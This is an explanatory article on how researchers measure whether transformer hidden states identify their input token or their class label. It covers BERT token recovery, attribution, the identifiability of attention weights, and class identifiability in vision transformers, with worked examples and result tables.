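# Measuring whether a transformer's internal representations identify its input or its label

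## What it means for a hidden state to identify an input or a label

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of vectors. Nearly all current language models and many image classifiers are transformers. The input is first split into tokens, which are word pieces in a text and small square patches in an image. The model turns each token into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors in sequence. A hidden state is the vector for one token position after a given layer, so a 20-token sentence in a 12-layer model yields 240 hidden states. Researchers who measure identifiability ask whether a single hidden state is enough to tell which input produced it, or which label belongs to that input.

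Inside a layer, attention comes first. For every position the model computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can look at, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match, and adds the result to the hidden state. A small feed-forward network (MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately and adds its own output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how language models answer questions about cause and effect, writes the step as

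u = h + Attn(h), h′ = u + MLP(u),

where h enters the layer and h′ leaves it. Both operations add to the old vector instead of overwriting it, so a trace of the original token can survive many layers. Attention is also the only place where information passes between positions. Whatever a hidden state reveals about the rest of the input must have come that way.

Which positions a token can attend to depends on the model. In BERT, a text model, every token attends to all the others, so the hidden state of the third word can carry information about the thirtieth. Decoder-only models, which include the GPT family and most chatbots, block attention to later positions. The hidden state at position 3 therefore doesn't depend on what follows and can't be used to recover the fourth token. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt. In vision transformers, as in BERT, every token attends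 to all the others. Most vision transformers also add a "class token", which doesn't represent any image patch, and use its hidden state to classify the image.

The output matrix, the model's last learned matrix, performs that reading. It turns a hidden state into one score per possible answer, with one answer per vocabulary token in a language model and one per class in an image classifier. Hidden states keep the same length from layer to layer, so a researcher can also apply the matrix to states from earlier layers or other positions. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, point out that many language models use a single matrix both to embed tokens at the start and to score them at the end, whereas a vision transformer embeds image patches and scores classes, using two unrelated matrices.

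### Four choices behind every measure

A hidden state identifies its input or label when the state is enough to pick out the right answer from a stated set of candidates. This means there is a function c such that c(h) is the right answer for every hidden state h under study. To measure this, a researcher has to choose a target, a candidate set, a decoder and a score.

The target is what we want to recover from the hidden state, such as the token at that position, the whole prompt, or the class of an image. The task gets harder as the candidate set grows. Picking a token out of the 58 in a longish sentence is much easier than picking it out of BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces. Whole prompts are too numerous to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens. The decoder turns the hidden state into a guess. It can be a nearest-neighbour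 lookup, a trained map, the model's own output matrix, or a search through possible inputs. The score defines what counts as success. An identifiability rate is the percentage of hidden states for which the correct candidate ranks first, whereas a rank-based score also gives some credit for second place.

Two studies with similar vocabulary can differ in target, candidates, decoder and score. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) try to recover the input token from a BERT hidden state. The candidates are the tokens of the same sentence, the decoder is a nearest-neighbour lookup (usually after a trained map), and the score is the percentage of tokens correctly identified. Vilas and colleagues adapted that measure to images. Their target is the image's class, the candidates are the model's output classes, the decoder is the output matrix, and the score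 is the rank of the correct class.

"Identifiability" has a different meaning in statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of data, so that enough data would determine its value. An appendix by Brunner and colleagues gives the example of a linear model y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with a single observation. If x₁ = x₂ = 1 and y = 10, then β = (3, 7) and β = (4, 6) fit equally well, so the data don't determine β. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to neural networks. They ask whether separate training runs arrive at the same representations, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation, and whether those representations match the hidden factors that generated the data. Those questions are about what training determines, whereas the measures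 described here concern the inputs of a single trained network with fixed weights. Two training runs could produce hidden states that are rotated relative to each other, and the states in each network could still identify every input.

### What chance alone would give

A rate can only be interpreted against its chance level. A rate of 5% is what random guessing achieves with 20 candidates, but with 1,000 candidates it is fifty times the chance level. The sentences that Brunner and colleagues used have between 26 and 92 tokens, so chance ranges from 1.1% to 3.8%. For an image classifier with 1,000 classes, chance is 0.1%. When Vilas and colleagues switched off attention between the patches in one such model, the identifiability rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is about chance.

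The chance level also depends on the score. A random ordering of 1,000 classes puts the correct one near the middle on average. If first place scores 1 and last place scores almost 0, this gives an average of about 0.5, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

One way to compare accuracies across candidate sets is to convert them into information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) does this with Fano's inequality. If a decoder picks correctly with probability p among N equally likely candidates, the hidden state must carry at least

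ln N − H(p) − (1 − p) ln(N − 1)

nats of information about the answer, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) and a nat is about 1.44 bits. At chance, p = 1/N, the bound is exactly zero. With 50 candidates, an accuracy of 25.5% gives 0.45 nats, out of the ln 50 ≈ 3.91 nats that it takes to settle the answer.

Trained decoders need a stricter baseline than 1/N, because a classifier with enough parameters can memorise its training examples. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses a control that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. The researchers assign every word form a random class, train an identical classifier on these random labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. They call the difference selectivity. A classifier that scores 95% on real labels and 80% on random ones has a selectivity of only 15 points.

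### Determined, decodable, used

People who write that a hidden state "contains" an answer may mean any of three things. They may mean that the state determines the answer, so inputs with different answers never produce the same state. They may mean that the answer is decodable, so a particular decoder can recover it from the state. Or they may mean that the model uses the information, so its output would change if the information were removed.

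A hidden state determines its input if no other input produces the same state. Two different inputs that share a state are called a collision, and a map without collisions is injective. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) claims this property for language models in its title. Whether a map is injective also depends on the set of candidate inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that the linear maps, normalisation and attention inside a transformer are not injective on arbitrary vectors, but that a model can still map different actual texts to different hidden states.

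The claim that a hidden state determines a label is weak. If no two inputs produce the same hidden state, the hidden state determines everything that the input determines, including the breed of the dog in a photograph, but the raw pixels also determine the breed. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's hidden state holds no information that was absent from the complete input, so the remaining questions are how the model organises that information and whether it uses it. An interesting claim about labels therefore has to specify a decoder, preferably a simple one.

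The exclusive-or problem shows how much hangs on that choice. Take a hidden state made of two numbers, each 0 or 1, and let the label be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Then (0,0) and (1,1) have label 0, while (0,1) and (1,0) have label 1. All four states differ, so they determine both the input and the label, and a lookup table with four entries never errs. Now allow only a linear classifier, which computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and answers 1 when the result is above zero. Seilkhan and Taizhanov (2026), in *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem*, go through the proof that no weights get all four right, a result they credit to Minsky and Papert:

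- (0,0) has label 0, so b ≤ 0.
- (1,0) and (0,1) have label 1, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0.
- Adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and hence w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0.
- (1,1) has label 0, which requires w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, a contradiction.

A linear decoder with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −0.5 classifies three of the four cases correctly, failing only on (1,1). No linear decoder does better, so the best accuracy is 75%, against a chance level of 50%, even though the states determine the label perfectly. A slightly richer decoder, a neural network with two hidden units, gets all four cases right by computing max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

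Changing the state also works. If we append the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate, the linear rule x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ > 0.5 classifies every input correctly, even though the first two coordinates already determine the product. Transformers can do something similar, as *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows with a toy transformer that processes true and false statements. Before the normalisation step, no linear classifier can separate the two kinds of statement, whatever the model's parameters. Normalisation divides each vector by its length, so a coordinate that was 1 in every vector becomes one over the length. Under a mild condition on the weights, the vectors for true and false statements have different lengths, so a threshold on that coordinate separates them. Normalisation therefore makes the label linearly decodable without adding information about the statement.

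In trained models, too, the result depends on the decoder. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines Pythia, a family of open language models with published training checkpoints. At step 512, early in training, a trained linear classifier can predict from the 6.9-billion-parameter model's hidden states whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, but applying the model's own output matrix does not yet reveal the difference. The classifier and the output matrix read the state along different directions. The same study took hidden states from step 256 of a smaller Pythia model and, without changing them, read them with the output machinery from step 1,000. This lowered the next-token prediction error by 1.50 nats.

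*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) makes this dependence on the decoder explicit by measuring "V-information", the amount of information about a property that decoders from a chosen family V can extract from a representation. The exclusive-or label has low V-information if V contains only linear classifiers. If V contains every possible function, the question is again whether the state determines the label.

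If a model uses a property, its representations must encode that property, so some decoder could recover it. But a decoder can also recover properties that the model doesn't use. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) treats the information a model could extract from its representations as an upper bound on what it does extract, and leaves open how close the two are. To find out which properties a model uses, researchers have to intervene on the model.

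Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the right closing bracket depends on the most recent bracket still open. Classifiers trained on the hidden states could recover how deeply each position was nested. Yet removing the directions that encode depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder test sets at all. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen link lowered it by about one. These results clearly separate what can be decoded from what the model uses, but the models have only two layers with one attention head each. Further experiments also showed that the depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes, so the finding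 that depth is "not used" holds for the removal the researchers tried but may not hold for others.

Larger models show a similar, though less clear, gap between what can be decoded and what controls predictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether linear maps could recover relations between a concept and its parent category in four language models, and whether the same directions could control the models' word predictions. Accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9 across models and subject areas. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often reasonably easy to decode, but the directions only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

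The clearest case is a hidden state that identifies the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* collected trials on which a language model had chosen the wrong value out of about 50, and trained a linear classifier to predict the right value from the final layer's hidden states. The classifier was correct 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance level. By Fano's formula, this accuracy corresponds to 2.32 nats of information about the right value. This is only a rough estimate, because selecting the trials that went wrong may also change how likely each value is.

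## Recovering the input word from BERT's hidden states

Researchers often explain a transformer's output with attention maps, which draw lines between the words of a sentence, with thicker lines for larger attention weights. After the first layer, however, attention combines hidden states that each already mix several words. A thick line from "strategy" to "growth" in layer 8 is informative about those two words only if the hidden state at the position of "growth" still represents "growth". Brunner and colleagues (ICLR 2020) list many papers that rely on this assumption without testing it. Some draw attention maps, some add up attention weights over several layers, and others train classifiers to read a word's properties from the hidden state at its position. The token identifiability rate began as a test of that assumption.

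### A trained map followed by a lookup

Write xᵢ for the vector that enters BERT at position i, and e for the hidden state at the same position after some layer. Brunner and colleagues build the decoder c, which has to return exactly xᵢ when given e, in two steps:

c(e) = NN(g(e)).

The map g turns the hidden state into a guess at the input vector. NN, the nearest-neighbour lookup, then picks the input vector from the same sentence that lies closest to the guess. The guess only has to lie closer to the correct input vector xᵢ than to that of any other token in the sentence. The researchers train one such map and count how often the lookup returns the right token. This percentage is a lower bound on the share of tokens that can be recovered, since a better map might recover tokens that the trained one misses.

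The researchers used the pre-trained BERT-Base model, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, and the 408 development examples of the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC). Each example consists of two sentences that may paraphrase each other. BERT processes the pair as one sequence, and the candidates come from both sentences. The examples contain 21,723 tokens, so every layer yields 21,723 pairs of hidden state and input vector. The researchers trained the maps on 70% of the data, used 15% to decide when to stop training, tested on the remaining 15%, and repeated this ten times with different splits. They kept all tokens of an example in the same part of each split, so no map was trained on a test sentence, although individual words such as "the" do recur across the parts.

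The researchers compared three versions of g. The first, an untrained baseline, leaves the hidden state unchanged, so the lookup compares it directly with the input vectors. The second is a linear map that multiplies the hidden state by a learned 768 × 768 matrix. The third is an MLP with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which can also capture non-linear relations. They ran each version with both L2 distance, which is the straight-line distance between two vectors, and cosine distance, which compares only their directions.

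With the linear map and cosine distance, the lookup still recovers 93% of the tokens from the last layer, compared with fewer than 2% for random guessing. The untrained baseline does much worse. Hidden states stay close to their own input vectors up to layer 4, after which the baseline's recovery rate falls roughly linearly with depth. A single matrix undoes most of that fall, so most of it must come from the later layers moving information about the word into other directions, not losing it.

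Cosine distance recovers more tokens than L2 distance, so the researchers conjecture that BERT encodes identity mainly in the angle of a hidden state. With cosine distance, the MLP is hardly better than the linear map, so a linear decoder can already access the information that identifies the token. More training data would probably not change the results much. On layer 11, an MLP recovered 74% of tokens when trained on half of the data, 80% with four-fifths and 82% with all of it. The pattern also held on two other datasets, CoLA and MNLI. Chance is 9% on CoLA, because its sentences are short, and 2.6% on MNLI.

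### Maps from other layers and for other words

Brunner and colleagues also applied each map to layers it had not been trained on. The linear map from layer 1 recovers less than 70% of input words at layers 11 and 12. The linear map from layer 12 recovers 94% at its own layer and even more at earlier ones, with a rate that rises almost steadily towards layer 1. They conclude that the nature of token identity changes with depth. A plausible reason for the asymmetry is that each layer adds context to the hidden state. Training on layer 12 makes a map discount the directions that hold this context, which does no harm in layer 1, where those directions are still nearly empty. Training on layer 1 does not make a map discount them, so the added context would interfere with its predictions at later layers.

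Even the map from layer 11 suddenly loses accuracy at layer 12. The researchers suspect the cause is BERT's second training task, predicting whether one sentence follows another. That task uses only the hidden state of a special marker at the start of the sequence, so it doesn't train the last layer to keep the hidden states at other positions orderly. To check this, they took versions of BERT further trained on two classification tasks, which also use only the marker, and tried to match each token's state after one layer with its state after the previous layer. For the last layer, the L2 lookup was much worse than in the original BERT, while the cosine lookup changed far less. The extra training seems to have altered the lengths of the final hidden states more than their directions.

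To measure how much a hidden state reveals about nearby words, the researchers also trained maps to recover the input vector one, two or three positions to the left or right. These maps sometimes succeed, but much less often than maps for the token's own position, and the success rate drops with distance and depth. Results also differ between left and right neighbours, even though BERT's training treats the two directions alike.

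### Only the words of one sentence compete

The lookup chooses among the tokens of a single sequence. Brunner and colleagues report an average length of 58 tokens, although 21,723 tokens in 408 examples gives an average of 53. The decoder only has to distinguish "growth" from "expansion" when both words occur in the same sequence, whereas BERT's full vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces contains many such near-synonyms.

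Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, repeated the untrained lookup with the whole vocabulary as candidates, in a version of BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They print results for only one review. At the position of "ashamed", the nearest word was "ashamed" in every layer up to the ninth. It ranked second in layer 10 and was no longer among the top five in layers 11 and 12. After the last layer, most positions in the review were closest to "scenery", "planned" or one of BERT's special markers. This example shows that the untrained lookup fails in the top layers, although the fine-tuning probably disturbed the last layer further. It doesn't show how well a trained map, which raised the rate to 93% in the original study, would do against 30,000 candidates.

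Similar words are the hardest to tell apart, and two studies have tested them directly. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) inserted pairs of easily confused tokens, such as 1847 and 1849 or ibuprofen and acetaminophen, into the same sentence templates. In a Llama-style language model with a billion parameters, the average distance between the two hidden states stayed near zero through most of the layers and grew only towards the end. States this close can still be distinct, and a trained map can magnify the difference. However, a lookup within one sentence almost never has to separate such pairs. Jaiswal and colleagues consider the problem serious enough to propose an architecture that adds the token's identity back in at every layer.

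The other study, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), tried to recover the input of decoder-only language models by comparing each guess with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. It failed most often on very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie so close together that a tiny error in the guess leads to the wrong token. A sentence of 58 tokens contains only a few such tokens to confuse.

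### Does position give the answer away?

The input vector xᵢ is the sum of three embeddings, which represent the word piece, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second sentence. Each position has a unique position embedding, so a hidden state that carried only its position and nothing about the word could in principle reach an identifiability rate of 100%.

Brunner and colleagues respond by citing Lin and colleagues (2019), who showed that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3. Tokens remain identifiable in much later layers, so position can't be the only clue, but this doesn't establish how many of the 93 percentage points depend on it.

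The experiment with neighbouring words is better evidence on this point, although the researchers didn't design it for this. If the hidden state identified its token through position alone, a linear map could learn to shift every position by one and recover the next token about as easily as the token itself. Neighbours are much harder to recover, so the word must contribute a good deal to identifying the token.

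Repeated words suggest that position matters too. In one MRPC example, both sentences contain "the foodservice pie business" and "long-term growth strategy". The two candidates for "business" have the same word embedding and differ only in their position and sentence embeddings. Under the strict definition, the lookup fails if it returns the wrong copy. A rate of 93% on pairs like this would be hard to reach unless the final hidden states kept some information about each token's position. The rate is therefore best understood as the percentage of hidden states that identify their own place in the sequence, whether through the word, the position or both.

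### The same question in other models

How long a word stays recoverable depends on what the model has learned to predict. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same six-layer architecture on three tasks: translating, predicting the next word, and predicting masked words as BERT does. To test whether hidden states distinguish similar words, they collected 1,000 states for each of 100 words and mixed them with 9,000 states of the ten words with the most similar embeddings. For example, they mixed states of "is" with states of "are", "was" and "were". They then checked how many of a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word.

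In the next-word model, the hidden states steadily lost the identity of the current word from layer to layer. The translation model lost much less. In the fill-in model, information about the word's identity first declined and then recovered in the top layers. A second method, which grouped five million hidden states into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a state's cluster gives about the word, produced nearly the same curves.

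Although BERT is trained to fill in missing words, its identifiability rate doesn't recover in the top layers. The discrepancy with Voita and colleagues' results may arise because they compare hidden states with one another within a layer, whereas the lookup on BERT compares them with the input vectors. States of the same word can cluster again without returning to their input vectors. BERT's additional sentence-prediction task may also be a factor.

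*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to repeating this work on recent models. It uses two decoder-only models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes that choose directly from the whole vocabulary, instead of using a map followed by a lookup. Separate probes predicted the current token, each of the three before it, and the next one. On ordinary text not used to train the probes, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually through the layers of Llama-2-7b, while accuracy for the next token rose. This agrees with the earlier result for next-word models.

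At some positions, the token becomes hard to recover far more abruptly. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into four pieces: "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At the last piece of such a word, the probes' accuracy on both the current token and the ones before it drops quickly in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure. They found it in 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia and in the names of people, places and works, but not at the first or middle pieces of a name. They also checked that the drop was not due to too few names in the probes' training data. They interpret erasure as the model replacing the arbitrary pieces with a representation of the whole word or name.

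At these positions, a linear probe can no longer identify the input token from its hidden state, although people who read attention maps assume that the hidden state still represents that token. Another decoder might still recover this information, as methods that reconstruct whole prompts from hidden states do for decoder-only models.

A hidden state can also identify a word token that the model never received. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) tested language models on words spelled out one character at a time, so the usual token for each word never appeared in the input. It compared the hidden states with the model's input embeddings and looked for that token among the best matches. At the best layer, recovery scores ranged from 51.1 to 96.8 across models and datasets.

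### How much of the word is left

A high identifiability rate tells us that the right token can be found, but not how much the hidden state owes to it. To measure the second quantity, Brunner and colleagues introduced Hidden Token Attribution. The idea is to change an input vector xᵢ very slightly and see how far the hidden state eⱼ moves. The derivative ∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ describes this response for every combination of input and output numbers, and its norm ‖·‖ condenses it into a single size. Dividing by the total over all input tokens gives the share of token i in the hidden state at position j:

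c(i, j) = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖.

The shares for one hidden state add up to 1. The method uses only the hidden state, not the model's final output, so it works the same way for any task.

The token's own share turns out to be small, and it shrinks with every layer:

| After layer | Median share of the token at the same position | Hidden states in which another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
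| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

With 58 tokens, an equal split would give each 1.7%, so the token's own share of 10.7% is still about six times that. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep more of their own input than determiners, prepositions and pronouns do. The remaining contribution comes mostly from nearby words, although distant words contribute more in the later layers. The special marker at the start of the sequence instead draws mainly on the tokens around the boundary between the two sentences, as one would expect if BERT uses the marker to decide whether the sentences belong together.

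In the last layer, another token influences the hidden state more than the original does in 30% of cases, but the lookup fails in only 7%. So for at least 23% of tokens, the lookup finds the original even though another token has more influence on the state.

The contradiction disappears because a word can have little influence on a hidden state and still be perfectly recoverable from it, or have more influence and not always be recoverable. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, (a, 9b), where a is +1 or −1 depending on the word at this position and b is +1 or −1 depending on its neighbour. Changing b moves the state nine times as far as changing a, so Hidden Token Attribution gives the word a share of 10% and the neighbour 90%. We can still identify the word every time from the first number. Now suppose the state is the single number a + b. Both words have a share of 50%, but when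 the sum is 0 we can't tell whether a was +1 and b was −1 or the other way round.

BERT's hidden states each have 768 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room to keep a word in some directions and its context in others. Something similar seems to happen in decoder-only models. *InTraVisTo* (2025), which presents a visualisation tool, reports that the embeddings of the input token and the predicted output token often coexist in the hidden state throughout the model's layers.

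Context can also help restore the word. BERT's designers selected 15% of the tokens in each training text for prediction. They replaced most of these with a mask symbol and some with random words, but left a tenth of them unchanged, and for those BERT has to output the token it received. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) compared models trained with and without these same-token predictions, estimating how much each layer revealed about the input token. Models trained with them lost some of this information at first and regained it in the last few layers, while models trained only on mask symbols never regained it. A word that is partly rebuilt from its surroundings would be easy to recover even though the surroundings receive most of the attribution.

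The attribution figures also have weaknesses. A derivative describes only very small changes, whereas replacing one word with another is a large change. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, checked the method inside single attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, where the attention weights show directly how much each input vector contributes. Attribution and attention weights correlated above 0.85 in 90% of BERT's heads. This is reassuring but covers only the easiest case, because a head just computes a weighted average. No comparable reference exists for twelve layers with their MLPs and normalisation steps. The method is also slow. *GlobEnc* (2022), which presents a competing method, reports that a modified version of the attribution method took about two hours on 256 short texts, against five seconds for all its other methods.

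### Attention weights that the output doesn't determine

Reading an attention map as an explanation also assumes that no other weights would have produced the same result. Brunner and colleagues tested this too. They call a head's attention weights identifiable if, for a given input, the head's output uniquely determines them.

An attention head can produce the same output from different sets of weights. For example, suppose the head averages the value vectors of three tokens, and these vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Equal weights of one third give an output of 2, as do weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and infinitely many others. Nothing later in the model can depend on which of these sets the head used.

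The general argument works by counting dimensions. For an attention head, let n be the number of tokens, A the n × n matrix of attention weights, and T the matrix whose rows are the value vectors after the head's final linear step. The head's output is AT.

- In BERT a head's value vectors have 64 numbers, so the rank of T, the number of its rows that are independent of one another, is at most 64.
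- If n is larger than 64, some of the rows are combinations of others. There are then non-zero vectors v with vT = 0, and they form a space of at least n − 64 dimensions. Adding such a v to a row of A leaves the output unchanged.
- The new weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of v must sum to 0. This costs at most one more dimension and leaves at least n − 65.
- The new weights must not be negative. The softmax function, which produces attention weights, makes all of them strictly positive, so a sufficiently small multiple of v is always safe.

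In the longest MRPC example, which has 92 tokens, each row of weights can change in at least 27 independent directions without affecting the output.

As a remedy, the researchers propose effective attention, which removes from A the part that T maps to zero. In the example with three tokens, every set of weights that gives the output 2 has the same effective attention, (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). These numbers sum to 6/7, so they are not a probability distribution, and in other cases some are negative. In BERT, raw and effective attention are the same for sequences shorter than 64 tokens and differ more as the length grows. Earlier work had found that the middle layers attend heavily to the marker that separates the two sentences. That peak disappears in effective attention, so it had no effect on the output. The calculation requires a matrix decomposition for each of BERT-Base's 144 heads, and *Effective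 Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) recommends running it on only a subset of the data when speed matters.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, wanted weights that remain probabilities. Their "efficient attention" removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor their sum, so each row still adds up to 1. The three-token example refutes their proof that no weight can be negative. The weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an output of 1.15. The only direction to remove is (1, −2, 1), and removing it leaves about 0.758, 0.333 and −0.092, which have the same sum and output but include a negative weight.

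Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. The original proof shows that other weights would give the same output, but not that the head could produce them. A head computes its weights from scores, and each score is the product of a query vector and a key vector. In BERT these vectors also have 64 numbers, so the matrix of scores has rank at most 64. An alternative set of weights counts only if it comes from such a matrix.

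Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens that they tested, they built 1,000 alternative attention weight matrices using the method in the original proof. The head couldn't have produced any of these alternatives, because they all required scores of rank higher than 64. The researchers conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the original proof suggests, though still not always unique.

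The experiment is weaker than it looks, because low-rank matrices are so rare among all matrices that random construction would miss them even if infinitely many gave the same output. Counting free numbers suggests that such matrices exist. For 92 tokens, weight matrices that come from scores of rank 64 have 64 × (2 × 92 − 65) = 7,616 free numbers. Fixing the head's output imposes 92 × 64 = 5,888 conditions, which leaves 1,728 free numbers, compared with 2,484 without the limit on rank. The objection therefore reduces the number of free numbers by about a third but, except in special cases, doesn't rule out alternative weights.

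The same count supports Bhardwaj and colleagues' suggestion to use shorter key and query vectors. With 32 numbers per vector instead of 64, there are only 4,832 free numbers for the 5,888 conditions, so we would no longer expect alternative weights. In their tests, a standard one-layer model was more accurate with a key size of 16 than with 64 on all ten text classification datasets, for example 84.6% against 80.3% on film reviews. They also enlarged the value vectors to 512 numbers, which kept the weights identifiable for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. However, these were small classifiers trained from scratch, and a large language model may need the longer keys.

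## Recovering the class from the image patches of a vision transformer

The lookup that recovers words from BERT needs a list of possible answers. A language model's embedding table provides one, because each word piece has its own row. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* explains that a vision transformer has no such table. It computes each embedding by multiplying the patch's pixel values by a learned matrix. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each number can take 256 values, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible patches. Hardly any patch occurs twice.

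Researchers could still use the patches of one image as candidates, as Brunner and colleagues used the words of one sentence, and check whether each hidden state identifies its own patch. That would measure how well the model preserves information about its input. Vilas and colleagues wanted to know how an image classifier arrives at its answer, so they tested whether each hidden state identifies the image's label instead.

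### From input words to class labels

With the class as the new target, the candidates become the classes the model can output, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Unlike in the BERT experiments, the chance level is the same for every input, because every image has the same list of candidates.

Vilas and colleagues also change the decoder, using the model's own output matrix, E, instead of training a map. E has one row per class. To score a class, the model takes the dot product of that class's row and the class token's final hidden state, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The researchers regard each row as a "class prototype", the pattern the model uses to detect the class. E can score a patch's hidden state in the same way. Researchers call this method the logit lens when they apply it to language models.

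The method is less obviously suitable for images than for text. Some language models embed and score words with the same matrix, so the directions that represent words at the input also represent them at the output. A vision transformer's two matrices are unrelated, so its architecture does not make the input direction for striped pixels resemble the direction that E maps to "zebra". E should therefore rank the classes more or less arbitrarily when applied to an early hidden state. Any improvement in later layers shows how far the model has moved the patch towards the representation it uses to predict classes.

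That movement can be gradual, and then a rank is more useful than a hit rate. If the correct class climbs from 500th to 20th place over several blocks (the name for layers in this literature), the hit rate stays at zero even though the rank has improved.

### The score and its chance level

The class identifiability score of a patch is

r = 1 − k / |C|,

where |C| is the number of classes and k is the position of the correct class when the classes are sorted from the highest score to the lowest. Positions start at 0, so the class in first place has k = 0.

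Take a model with five classes and hidden states of only two numbers, and a patch whose hidden state is (2, 1):

| Class | Row of E | Class score | Position k | r if this class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Fox | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Wolf | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Bear | (−1, 1) | −1 | 4 | 0.2 |

If the photograph shows a fox, the patch scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.2, or 1/|C|, although Vilas and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1. Counting positions from 1 would lower the minimum to 0, but it would also lower the maximum to 1 − 1/|C|. With 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.001, so the difference hardly matters.

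A random ranking gives an average score of (|C| + 1) / (2|C|), which is 0.6 for five classes, 0.505 for 100 and 0.5005 for 1,000. High averages can be misleading when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, a score of 0.95 means the correct class ranks 51st.

The class identifiability rate is stricter because it counts only patches with a score of exactly 1. Its chance level is 1/|C|, or 0.1% for ImageNet.

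### Results for seven vision transformers

Vilas and colleagues tested seven models. For all but one they used ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet in which annotators have outlined the object in each picture, and sampled five validation images per class. The instructions for their code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, refer to the version with 919 classes, which would make 4,595 images. The rates are for hidden states after the last block:

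| Model | Distinguishing feature | Class identifiability rate | Images with at least one patch scoring 1 | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 blocks, 32-pixel patches | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 blocks, 16-pixel patches | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 blocks, 16-pixel patches | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| MIIL | Better labels in pre-training | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
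| Refinement | Extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
| GAP | Classifies from the average of the patches, without a class token | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |
| CIFAR100 | Fine-tuned on a dataset with 100 classes | 90.35% | – | – |

The CIFAR100 model has the highest rate but also the easiest task, since its chance level is 1%, ten times that of the others. Fano's inequality allows a rough comparison. A rate of 90.35% among 100 classes implies that a patch carries at least 3.8 nats of information about the label, while MIIL's 78.52% among 1,000 classes implies at least 4.8. By this measure, the CIFAR100 model is slightly behind the plain ViT-B/16.

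The GAP model has the lowest rate, even though it is the only one that classifies directly from the patches. This is possible because, apart from a normalisation step, scoring the average of the patches is the same as averaging their scores, and the correct class can have the highest average score without scoring highest in each patch. For example, if it ranks second in every patch and a different class ranks first each time, it can still have the highest average.

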